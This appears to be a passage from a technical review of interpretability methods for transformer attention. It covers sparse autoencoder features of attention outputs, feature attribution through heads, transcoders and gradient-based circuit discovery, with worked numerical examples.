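| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

Across the layers of GPT-2 Small, 80% of the inspected features were interpretable on average. The intervals are wide because the raters inspected only 30 features from each dictionary of 24,576 or 49,152. Layer 8 looks less interpretable than layers 2 and 4, but the sample is too small to rank most pairs of layers. The raters excluded dead features, which almost never activate, so the percentages describe only live features.

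Loss recovered is a generous measure because it compares the SAE's reconstruction with zeroing the whole layer, which does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the measure to match Bricken and colleagues, whose SAE on MLP activations recovered 79%. The Gemma-2B result is the weakest evidence in the table because it covers a single layer and the SAE needed about 90 active features to recover 75% of the loss.

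### Three families of features

Kissane and colleagues found three kinds of features in every model they studied. Induction features predict a particular token because it followed the current token earlier in the text. Local context features are active over a short stretch of text with a clear end, such as a question. High-level context features stay active over most of a text on some subject, such as pets. All three depend on information from earlier positions, as one would expect of attention.

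The group examined one induction feature from the two-layer model. It is active on a repeated token if "board" followed that token earlier. For example, after "blackboard" has appeared, the feature is active on a later "black". The group wrote a simple rule for this pattern and compared it with the feature. Strong activations matched the rule closely, but many weak ones were false positives. In a million tokens, the rule matched 68 tokens where the feature was inactive. The group checked all 68 by hand and judged that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because another repeated phrase was a better guide to the next token.

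In random repeated text, the feature was active only where "board" came next, which suggests it was not a general signal of repetition. It also does not seem to have meant simply that "board" was likely, because it stayed inactive in a sentence about a student running her fingernails "on a chalk", where the next word is obvious. It became active once the group added an earlier mention of a chalkboard.

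The feature's effects fit this reading. It directly raises "board" more than any other output token. When the group removed the feature, 82% of the total increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. A single induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. Most of the head's contribution came from earlier "board" tokens, and for strong activations that share exceeded 99.9%.

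Hundreds of other features were similar. Kissane and colleagues selected 586 for which the same induction head had a share of at least 60%, then tested each on texts containing the token it promotes. A feature passed if, in more than 60% of cases, it was inactive before the first occurrence of a phrase and active before later ones. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 control features with little weight on that head. This agreement between weights and behavior is good evidence that head attribution works, at least for features that one head dominates.

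GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If a model has a separate induction feature for each token, a dictionary of 16,000 or even 50,000 features is too small to hold all of these induction features.

Context features varied in how many heads they depended on. For a feature active in questions that begin with "Which", three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Together, the heads mainly brought forward information from the word "Which", and the feature raised the probability of a question mark. The pets feature was simpler, because one head can attend to earlier words like "dog" and "canine" and carry their information forward.

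GPT-2 Small also had feature families that the group did not find in the two-layer model. Successor features continue a sequence, such as 15, 16, 17, and suppression features lower the probability of a word that has already appeared. Judging by the weights, both families came from heads that other researchers had already linked to these behaviors. A less expected attention-layer feature completed phrases like "two and a half". It recognized "and" after a number, which an MLP might be expected to do because it can combine two conditions at one position.

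### What the features say about heads

Kissane and colleagues surveyed GPT-2 Small by examining ten features per head, which they chose using head attribution. In the first layers, the features mostly concerned single tokens and pairs of tokens. Toward the middle they became more abstract, and one head in layer 7 specialized in phrases of reasoning and justification. In the last layer, the features were mostly grammatical.

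For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related, which makes them the group's candidates for single-role heads. The other 130 heads are the basis for the estimate that 90% of heads are polysemantic. Eight of those 130 had a common theme with only one or two exceptions, and counting them as single-role heads would lower the estimate to 85%. The estimate also depends on how broadly a role is described. All ten features of one head in layer 5 tracked context, but the annotator counted it as polysemantic because the contexts were unrelated.

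The ten features are also a biased sample, since the method selects those that depend mostly on one head and so misses whatever a head does jointly with others. A head with one prominent role and several minor ones could therefore look as if it had only one. The group checked the result without SAEs for one head in layer 10. Judging by its features, this head seemed to both copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and complete web addresses. The group built a set of texts for each task and disabled the layer's heads one at a time. Disabling this head did the most damage on both tasks.

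The features also helped with the older question of why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of head 5.1 were active mainly when at least two tokens in a row had appeared before, as in "A B C … A B", where C comes next. This suggested that head 5.1 requires a longer match than head 5.5, for which a single repeated token is enough.

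Kissane and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how much attention each head gives to the token that induction would copy. On random repeated sequences, head 5.1 gave that token less than 0.3 of its attention when only one token matched and more than 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5 already gave it about 0.7 with a one-token match. In real text with a two-token match, they then replaced the first of the two tokens in the second occurrence, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, whereas head 5.5 still gave 0.43.

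The two heads therefore have at least partly different roles. In a small attention-only model, by contrast, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found long-match induction in both induction heads, as the group notes. Output features were also useful here because they gave the group a hypothesis about attention that it could test directly on attention patterns.

### The "and" signal in indirect object identification

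In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the signal at the second "John" carries information about where the name first appeared. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did not find out how the signal encodes this location. It could have encoded the position in the text, for instance, or the distance between the two mentions.

Kissane and colleagues decomposed the output of attention layer 5 at the second mention. They removed one feature at a time and measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Hundreds of features were active at this position in at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average difference by more than 0.2 when removed. All three were active on repeated tokens. One seemed to indicate that the token had earlier followed "and", as "John" does in the example, and the other two that it had come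 before "and", as "John" does in "When John and Mary went to the store".

This suggested that the signal is simply whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". The group tested this without SAEs by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the name's second mention with outputs recorded on altered prompts. On their scale, 100% is the logit difference of the intact model, and 0% is the logit difference when these outputs are set to zero.

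- In one test the altered prompts had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference.
- In the other test the only change was from "and" to "alongside". The model kept 43%.

The first result is strong evidence against absolute position and distance, since the group had scrambled both. The second shows that the word "and" itself matters, though not that it is all that matters, and rules out a general signal such as "second name in the sentence". With other replacements, the share ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus", so words that join names in a similar way may partly stand in for "and". Some of the remaining difference may come from the identity of the repeated name, which this test left unchanged.

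The SAEs could not explain the whole circuit. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the real activations with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, the SAEs of layers 1 to 6 left the logit difference roughly intact. Those of layers 0, 7 and 8 reduced it noticeably. The layer 0 SAE recovers 99% of the loss on ordinary text, so a high average score does not guarantee that an SAE preserves a particular circuit. The SAEs of layers after 8 increased the logit difference, but they also changed the model's other predictions a good deal, so the group took the increase as a sign of damage. They suspected that the late layers, which include the name movers, use many features specific to one name, and that these occur too rarely in training for an SAE to learn.

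### Dead features and the space attention uses

A larger dictionary might capture such rare features, but on attention outputs much of a large dictionary goes to waste. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, traced the waste to the shape of the activations. They measured how evenly activations spread over the available directions with a quantity called effective rank. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the sizes of the variation along the principal directions of the data, then

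$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Two directions with equal variation have an effective rank of 2. If one has nine times the variation of the other, the effective rank is about 1.4.

Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The attention output of a middle layer had an effective rank of about 2,520, or roughly 60% of those dimensions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream had effective ranks of about 90%. Keeping only the 39% of directions in which the attention output varied most was enough to preserve over 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions. Preserving as much for an MLP output required 95% of the directions.

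Attention outputs also had low rank in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, though their rank was not always lower than the residual stream's. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, for example, the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output.

A likely reason is that heads write to overlapping directions. In GPT-2 Small, twelve heads with 64 dimensions each can fill all 768 dimensions only if no two heads share any. Wang, Ge and colleagues offered overlap as an intuitive explanation in their preprint, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* gives it as the cause.

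An SAE usually starts with random feature directions. If the data hardly vary along a feature's starting direction, that feature may never become active enough to learn. The table shows how many features were dead (inactive over ten million tokens) in SAEs with 32,768 features and an L0 of 32.

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output: effective rank | Attention output: dead features | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead features |
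|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 90% | 3,664 | 7% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 80% | 3,611 | 46% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 70% | 3,634 | 0.3% |

Attention outputs are worse in every row, but rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same effective rank, yet 46% of features are dead in one and almost none in the other. Wang, Ge and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

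Their remedy is to initialize all features within the 768 directions, out of 4,096, where the data vary most. With 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, this cut the average number of dead features in layer 15 from about 16,100 to 4. With a million features, the dead share fell from 87% to below 1% only when they combined this initialization with an optimizer that doesn't update inactive features.

Reviving dead features reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error by only 5%, and a blind comparison found no significant difference in how readable the features were. The 60% figure does not apply directly to the SAEs of Kissane and colleagues, because Wang, Ge and colleagues measured attention outputs after the output matrix, which they found removes some of the variation.

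### What an output feature leaves unexplained

Like the "Aunt Sally" graph, output features show what the heads wrote but not why they attended where they did. Even a perfect dictionary would not show this, because the attention weights are already multiplied into the values in $z$. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 1 contributes the same as a weight of 0.45 on a value of 2. Kissane and colleagues list the query-key circuits among the things their work leaves unexplained.

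In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 progress report, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team confirmed that SAE features of attention outputs are broadly interpretable and include induction and succession features. They also added such features to attribution graphs, which trace a model's output on one prompt back through its active features. An edge in these graphs would otherwise sum over every path through the heads of all layers. Adding the features shows at which layer and position attention acted, and gives each such step a feature that an analyst can look up.

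The team found this moderately useful, but less so than they had hoped. Many of the new features resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. The features also did not help explain how attention patterns form.

Jermyn and colleagues also objected that an output feature has no fixed assignment to heads, because the heads that activate it vary from prompt to prompt. This is compatible with weight-based head attribution, because its fixed shares describe the dictionary rather than what happens on a given text. They also objected that an output feature is visible only at the position that receives the information, so an analyst can't see where its source counterpart would be active. For these reasons, the team generally preferred multi-token transcoders, which learn features at the source and carry them to the destination along the layer's own attention patterns. SAEs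 remained easier to train, because training them requires activations from only one position at a time rather than a whole text.

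## How can a feature be traced back through the value path?

If an analyst takes the attention pattern as given, the value path is linear, so the analyst can trace a feature back through the heads to earlier positions. Three groups published ways of doing this in May and June 2024. Their methods use different dictionaries and handle MLP layers differently, but all three use the same formula for the effect of one feature on another through a head.

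### The weight of an edge

Take a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a later target feature $t$ at position $i$. While the target is active, its activation is the dot product of its encoder direction $e_t$ with the residual stream at position $i$, plus a constant bias. That residual stream contains the output of a head, $\sum_m A_{im} W_O W_V x_m$. The stream at position $j$ in turn contains the source feature's own part, $a_s d_s$. Following only these terms gives the contribution stated earlier, with the output and value matrices written out:

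$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = a_s \times A_{ij} \times \left( e_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s \right).$$

If several heads connect the two positions, each adds a term of this form. The frozen normalisation divisors only multiply the edge by a constant on a given prompt.

Suppose the source has an activation of 4 and the product in brackets is 0.6. In the earlier softmax example, a score of 6 against a rival's 4 produced a weight of 0.88. With this weight the edge is

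$$4 \times 0.88 \times 0.6 \approx 2.11.$$

In the same example, removing a query feature lowered the score from 6 to 0 and the weight to 0.018. The edge is then

$$4 \times 0.018 \times 0.6 \approx 0.04.$$

The source feature and the trained weights are the same in both cases, yet one edge is about 49 times the other. The source activation would have to fall from 4 to about 0.08 to weaken the edge as much with the attention weight still at 0.88. If the target has a bias of −1 and no other input, its activation is 1.11 in the first case and it is inactive in the second. The query feature accounts for 2.07 of the 2.11, but a graph of the value path has no edge from it to the target.

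### Splitting a feature by head and by position

Kissane and colleagues based direct feature attribution (DFA) on the same arithmetic. Because their dictionaries read $z$, before the output matrix, $W_O$ drops out. A feature's encoder direction $w$ splits into one slice $w_h$ per head. Apart from biases, the feature's activation before the ReLU is

$$f^{\text{pre}} = \sum_h w_h \cdot z_h = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij} \left( w_h \cdot v^h_j \right).$$

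The terms of the first sum are DFA by head. They don't require a frozen pattern, because they only divide up what the heads have already produced. Grouping the terms of the double sum by $j$ gives DFA by source position. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three positions, and the products $w_h \cdot v^h_j$ are 3, 1 and −4. The positions contribute 2.1, 0.2 and −0.4, so the head contributes 1.9 in total.

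DFA covers a single attention layer. To go further back, Kissane and colleagues repeated the split, using SAEs for the residual stream as well as their own for attention outputs. Recursive DFA freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation, then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose an attention-layer feature that is active at some destination position.
2. Split its activation by source position and select a position that contributes a lot.
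3. Split that position's contribution into residual-stream features, a bias and an error term.
4. Choose one of these residual-stream features and split its activation among everything that earlier parts of the model wrote at that position: the token and position embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs.
5. Split an important attention output into the features of that layer's SAE.
6. Choose one of those features, treat the source position as the new destination, and return to step 1.

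In one of their examples, the group used the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" and traced back from a feature in attention layer 10 at the last token. The word "is" contributed 0.52 to this feature, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11, while the marker at the start of the text contributed −0.27. The group then followed a residual-stream feature at "is" back to attention layer 2 and found a feature there for tokens that come after "Dave". Information about the name had therefore reached the end of the prompt through "is".

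Attention patterns alone would not have revealed what information "is" carried, but this path accounts for only a small part of the activation. The error term supplied 0.13 of the 0.52 from "is", more than any single feature, and the feature that the group followed supplied 0.06. The largest input to that feature, about 3.1, came from an MLP layer, where recursive DFA had to stop. Attention layers 2 and 3 supplied about 2.6 and 2.2, and recursive DFA could continue through them.

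### Getting past the MLP layers

An MLP layer stops the trace because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose a neuron with a ReLU receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another, so its output is 1. Without the second feature its output would be 3, and without the first it would be 0. The effect of each feature therefore depends on the other, and a typical SAE feature draws on many neurons.

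An analyst could also freeze the neurons. He et al. did this for their Othello model by recording which neurons were on and treating that as constant. The trace can then continue, but its edges are specific to one prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate this drawback in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. In their example, a feature after an MLP layer depends, on one prompt, on an earlier feature for Polish surnames. From that prompt alone, an analyst can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether some Polish surnames would not.

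Transcoders remove this stop. A transcoder also has a ReLU, but the ReLU applies to a feature that the analyst can read, so the analyst can interpret the feature and continue the trace. While the feature is active, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so the direct edges between transcoder features at one position have the same weights on every prompt.

Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M and rated them without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

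With transcoders in place, the attention weight is the main number on an edge that still changes from prompt to prompt. The normalisation divisors change too, but Dunefsky and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it is reasonable to treat them as constants.

### Pulling a feature back through a head

To trace a transcoder feature through attention, Dunefsky and colleagues turn its encoder direction into a new direction at the source position:

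$$p = A_{ij}\, W_{OV}^\top e_t.$$

They call the first factor the attention score, but it is the pattern weight, because it multiplies the head's output directly. Anything at the source position that contributes a vector $y$ to the residual stream adds $y \cdot p$ to the target. In our example, the source direction $d_s$ has a dot product of $0.88 \times 0.6 = 0.528$ with $p$. Multiplying this by the activation of 4 gives 2.11, as before.

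The analyst can then treat $p$ as the encoder direction of a feature at position $j$. Its dot products with the decoder directions of earlier transcoders show which features the head carried forward, and its dot products with the token embeddings show which words would have the largest direct effect. The analyst can also pull $p$ back through an earlier head to a still earlier position. The search extends every path one step at a time, keeps only those with the largest attributions, and finally merges them into one graph.

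Dropping $A_{ij}$ from $p$ leaves only trained weights, which show what the head would carry to the target from any position it attended to. Dunefsky and colleagues used $p$ both with and without $A_{ij}$ on the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had already shown that MLP layer 10 matters for this task. Dunefsky and colleagues traced transcoder features in that layer back through head 1 of attention layer 9 to features in the first MLP layer.

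Dunefsky and colleagues then ran all 100 versions of the prompt, each with a different two-digit number in the first year. They selected the layer 10 features whose activation varied most and examined their connections through the same head. On these prompts, the strongest connections led to first-layer features for two-digit numbers. When they used only the weights, the strongest connections also led to features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. They hadn't expected this, because only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The three features that varied most responded to years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years that follow.

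The agreement between weights and prompts is good evidence that the head carries the number to the features that compare years, but it doesn't explain how the head finds the number. The prompt also contains "17", another two-digit number, and nothing in the trace shows why the head takes its information from "37" instead.

Attention was harder to trace when a feature drew on many heads at once. In nine case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature in layer 8 responds to from circuits alone, without reading the texts that activate it. They count five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one failure, the trace spread over many heads and earlier tokens. It turned up words including "estimated", "total" and "amount", so the group guessed that the feature responds to phrases like "with a total estimated", but it responds to a broader stretch of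 context. The group says that directions pulled back through attention were often harder to interpret in other cases too.

Dunefsky and colleagues leave out the QK circuit. They acknowledge that fixing the attention pattern hides how features shape later attention patterns, but argue that the OV circuit is still very informative because it determines what the head takes from each token. For future work, they suggest extending transcoders to the computation of attention patterns, which would mean approximating the softmax.

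### The linear computation graph

Ge and colleagues combined the same ingredients into a graph of the whole model. They run GPT-2 Small once with transcoders in place of its MLP layers and record which features are active. Each active feature $u$ becomes a node, with activation

$$a_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, a_v \Big).$$

If $u$ belongs to a transcoder and $v$ is an earlier feature at the same position, the direct edge weight $k_{v,u}$ is a product of trained weights. If $u$ belongs to the SAE on an attention layer's output, $k_{v,u}$ also contains the recorded attention weight, summed over the heads of that layer:

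$$k_{v,u} = \sum_h A^h_{ij} \left( e_u^\top W^h_O W^h_V\, d_v \right).$$

A trace back from any node ends at features of the word embeddings, at position embeddings or at error terms. Each endpoint's attribution is its activation times the edge weights along a path to the starting node, summed over all such paths. Ge and colleagues prove that these attributions add up to the starting node's activation. To measure how much of an output a smaller graph explains, they remove the error terms, then the nodes with small attributions, and add up the attributions of the remaining endpoints.

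The group considers it an advantage that this test requires no intervention in the model. When a head is disabled, other heads sometimes take over its function, which makes it look less important than it was. Adding up attributions avoids this problem, but it doesn't test whether the attention patterns would stay the same if the removed nodes were really absent.

### A circuit for brackets

Besides induction and IOI, Ge and colleagues applied this approach to a small circuit in the first two layers of GPT-2 Small. In the SAE for the second attention layer, they found a feature that is active on tokens inside square brackets and more active inside nested ones. They traced it on texts such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4".

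The bracket feature's main positive input comes from an opening-bracket feature in the first MLP layer, and a closing-bracket feature in the same layer suppresses it. The opening-bracket contribution was 104.1% of the bracket feature's activation at the "1" tokens, 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". On average, 83.8% of this contribution came through a single head, and the suppression went through the same head.

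A share can exceed 100% because the activation is the sum of positive and negative contributions. At "1", all the other inputs together came to −4.1% of the activation, so they offset little of the opening bracket's contribution. At "3", they came to −214.2%. By then the inner bracket has closed, and the contributions from the two opening brackets and one closing bracket largely cancel.

An invented example shows how the attention weights affect this balance. Suppose the head puts 0.20 of its attention on the outer opening bracket, 0.30 on the inner one and 0.34 on the closing bracket. If full attention to an opening bracket would add 10 to the feature and full attention to a closing bracket would subtract 10, the three contributions are 2, 3 and −3.4. The feature's activation is then 1.6, and the opening brackets contribute 5, or about 313% of it. If the closing bracket instead received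 0.50, with the extra attention taken from tokens that aren't brackets, the activation would be zero. The model would no longer mark "3" as inside a bracket, even though the features and trained weights were unchanged.

The 314.2% share also doesn't measure the effect of removing the opening-bracket feature. The bracket feature's activation can't fall below zero, so the removal could reduce it by at most 100%. It would also change where the head attends, because the head's attention to brackets depends partly on the opening-bracket feature.

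Ge and colleagues did examine the attention pattern in this case. The head is the one mentioned earlier that attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a bias. The bias interacts with the same bracket features that the head copies, so these features explain much of both where the head attends and what it copies, and this circuit is more fully explained than most. The bias does not explain why attention to an opening bracket is strong just after it and weakens as the text goes on. A constant bias interacting with the same bracket feature gives the same score from every later token, so the decline must come from other parts of the score or from the growing number of tokens that share the attention.

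### How exact the graph is

Ge and colleagues describe their graph as strictly linear, with no approximation of any nonlinear function. The contributions do add up exactly for one prompt under its recorded pattern, once error terms and biases are included. (The formula for a node above leaves out the encoder's constant bias, so a complete account needs one more endpoint for it.)

Adding up exactly is a weak requirement, though, because contributions can sum to the output without matching the effect of removing an input. For example, suppose we write $x^2$ as $x \times x$, with $x = 1 + 2$. If we treat one factor as a constant 3, the two parts contribute $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$, which sum to exactly 9. But removing the 2 leaves $1^2 = 1$, so the output falls by 8, not 6. Ge and colleagues make the same point in an appendix, where they call treating the nonlinear part as a constant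 "nothing but trivial" unless the analyst also explains how the inputs shape that part or shows that it barely varies.

The graph is exact for the modified model that the group runs, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. The transcoders explain between 73% and 94% of the variance in the MLP outputs, depending on the layer, so the attention patterns may differ somewhat from the original model's.

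The trained weights limit the values an edge can take on a new prompt. In our example, the source has an activation of 4 and the fixed product is 0.6. Ignoring changes in normalisation, if the source is equally active there, its edge through this head must lie between 0 and 2.4, because an attention weight lies between 0 and 1. We therefore know the edge's sign and maximum, but not where in that range it falls.

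With two heads we may not even know the sign. Suppose a second head connects the same features with a fixed product of −0.5. If the first head has a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.018, the combined edge is

$$4 \times (0.88 \times 0.6 - 0.018 \times 0.5) \approx 2.08.$$

If the two attention weights are swapped, it is

$$4 \times (0.018 \times 0.6 - 0.88 \times 0.5) \approx -1.72.$$

The source feature then suppresses the target on one prompt and promotes it on another. Averaging the edge over many prompts could hide this, since two strong effects in opposite directions can average to near zero. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is specific to certain inputs and might not generalise, which they regard as a tradeoff for its finer detail.

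## What do gradients reveal about attention, and what do they leave mixed together?

A graph with frozen attention patterns has no edges from the features that made a head attend where it did. Another line of work in 2024 kept their influence by differentiating the model's output through the whole attention layer, including the softmax, to estimate each feature's effect. This estimate combines the feature's effect on where heads attend with the effect of the content it supplies in a single number.

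### Estimating effects without rerunning the model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. They trained SAEs on the outputs of each attention and MLP layer and on the residual stream after each layer. The error terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They kept these terms as nodes, so the graph records how much of an effect runs through parts that nobody can interpret.

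To measure a node's effect, they compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" (clean) and "The teachers" (patch), using a metric $m$ such as $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt but $a$ takes its value from the patch prompt:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

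Measuring this exactly takes one run of the model per node. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a linear estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the derivatives for all nodes at once. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which average the derivative over $N = 10$ points between the two values:

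$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The cost grows with the number of points and with the depth of the model, which was affordable for a model this small.

Edges need a similar shortcut. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges between heads, MLPs and the residual stream, before anyone splits them into features. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) had already ranked such edges by gradient. Marks and colleagues extended the idea to features. For a residual-stream feature $s$ and a feature $t$ on the output of the next attention layer, their estimate is

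$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(s \to t) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_t} \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} \cdot \big(a_s^{\text{patch}} - a_s^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb has to agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". In the circuit Marks and colleagues found, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural. At the next token, other features detect the start of a relative clause. At the last token of the clause, attention brings in information about the subject, and later features promote the matching verb form. A circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" shares more than 85% of its features with this one.

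To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with all nodes averaged. They kept 86 nodes so that they could label each one by hand, and this circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21. That is well below what they report for their four agreement tasks in general, where fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance and about 1,500 neurons explain half. The scores also leave out the first two layers, which respond to specific words and so don't carry over to new sentences.

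Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. But the attention dictionaries were not especially sparse, with 127 to 215 features active at once, depending on the layer, compared with 3 to 21 in the GPT-2 Small dictionaries of Kissane and colleagues.

Node effects can be useful even without edges. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Its circuit had 67 features, and they removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 88%, and its output matched gender 54% of the time, which is close to chance, down from 87%.

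Interpreting the edges is harder. In the agreement circuit, features for the start of a clause help bring the subject's number to the end. The size of an edge doesn't show whether these features guide the attention head to the right position or are part of what it copies.

### What one edge adds together

The middle factor of the edge formula, $\partial a_t / \partial a_s$, contains the whole attention layer. Take a single head, with the source at an earlier position $j$ and the target active at position $i$. Let $u_m = e_t^\top W_{OV}\, x_m$ be what position $m$ would add to the target if it had all the attention, and let $\bar{u} = \sum_m A_{im} u_m$ be what the head actually adds. Leaving out normalisation, the derivative is

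$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} = \underbrace{A_{ij}\; e_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s}_{\text{through the value}} + \underbrace{A_{ij}\,(u_j - \bar{u})\; x_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_s}_{\text{through the key}}.$$

The first term is the value-path edge from the previous section. The second measures how much the source feature raises the score at its position, times how much the target would gain from extra attention there. If the source is at position $i$ itself, it also affects the query, which adds a third term:

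$$\sum_m A_{im}\,(u_m - \bar{u})\; d_s^\top W_{QK}\, x_m.$$

As before, the terms of several heads add up, and Pythia's rotary encodings make $W_{QK}$ depend on distance.

The earlier example, with a score of 6 against a rival's 4, shows what happens to the edges. Suppose the token "Sally" has a name feature that supplies the content, with an activation of 4 and a fixed product of 0.6. A separate feature on "Sally", for a name that follows "Aunt", interacts with an "Aunt" feature in the query to produce the score of 6. The rival position adds nothing to the target. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's activation gives the following values.

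| Feature | Role | Gradient times activation | Actual loss to the target if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on "Sally" | Value | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| "Follows Aunt" on "Sally" | Key | 1.51 | 2.07 |
| "Aunt" at the current token | Query | 1.51 | 2.07 |

A graph with a frozen pattern would contain only the first edge. The gradient adds the other two, so the first "Aunt" can enter the circuit through the key. But all three edges have the same type and target, and the graph doesn't mark which two control attention. The edges sum to 5.14, more than the 2.11 the head adds, partly because of the double counting of query-key products described earlier.

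The graph also doesn't show that the query and key features work as a pair. Like the earlier one-sided lists, the key edge sums over every query feature that the key feature could match. If ten query features each contributed a little, the edge could have the same weight as in our example, where one contributes everything.

When one feature acts through both the attention pattern and its value, the two contributions can cancel. A feature that adds 1.51 by attracting attention and subtracts 1.51 through its value has an edge of zero. An analyst could separate the two with a second backward pass that treats the attention pattern as a constant, which gives the value part. Subtracting that from the full gradient leaves the query-key part. The edge formula of Marks and colleagues uses only the full gradient.

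For text without a fixed template, "Sparse Feature Circuits" sums each edge over token positions. This made it possible to generate thousands of circuits automatically, including one for number sequences in which attention features for induction and succession work together. But the summed graph doesn't show which tokens attention connected.

### When the softmax is saturated

In the table, the gradient underestimates the effect of removing the key feature by about a quarter. The error can be far larger when the softmax is saturated, meaning one position has nearly all the attention and small score changes barely alter the pattern.

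The slope of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1 - A)$. With the scores of 6 and 4, the slope is about 0.105. If the score is 14 and the rival's is still 4, the weight is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.000045, so the gradient predicts that lowering the score to 0 will reduce the weight by about 0.0006. The true reduction is 0.98, more than 1,500 times as much, so a feature that fully determines where the head attends can appear irrelevant when measured by its gradient.

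Integrated gradients help because they average the gradient over several points, some of which lie where the softmax is steep. With ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 12.6, the estimated reduction is 0.99, close to the true value of 0.98. But Marks and colleagues use this average only for nodes, and their edge formula takes both derivatives at the clean prompt. Their graph can therefore contain an important feature whose edge into a saturated head is far too weak. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies the average to edges between whole components, which requires a separate gradient computation for each step.

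Kramár and colleagues correct the problem at the softmax itself. They treat each head's query, key and value at each position as separate nodes. For a changed query, they recompute the attention pattern exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \sum_k \big(A_{ik}^{\text{patch}} - A_{ik}^{\text{clean}}\big)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ik}}.$$

For a changed key, only one score in each row changes, by some amount $\Delta s$. The new weight on that position is

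$$A' = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{A}{1-A} + \Delta s\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and the weights on the other positions keep their proportions to one another. In the saturated example, the logarithm is 10 and $\Delta s$ is −14, which gives $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.018$, the exact answer. Correcting all queries and keys costs less than two forward passes.

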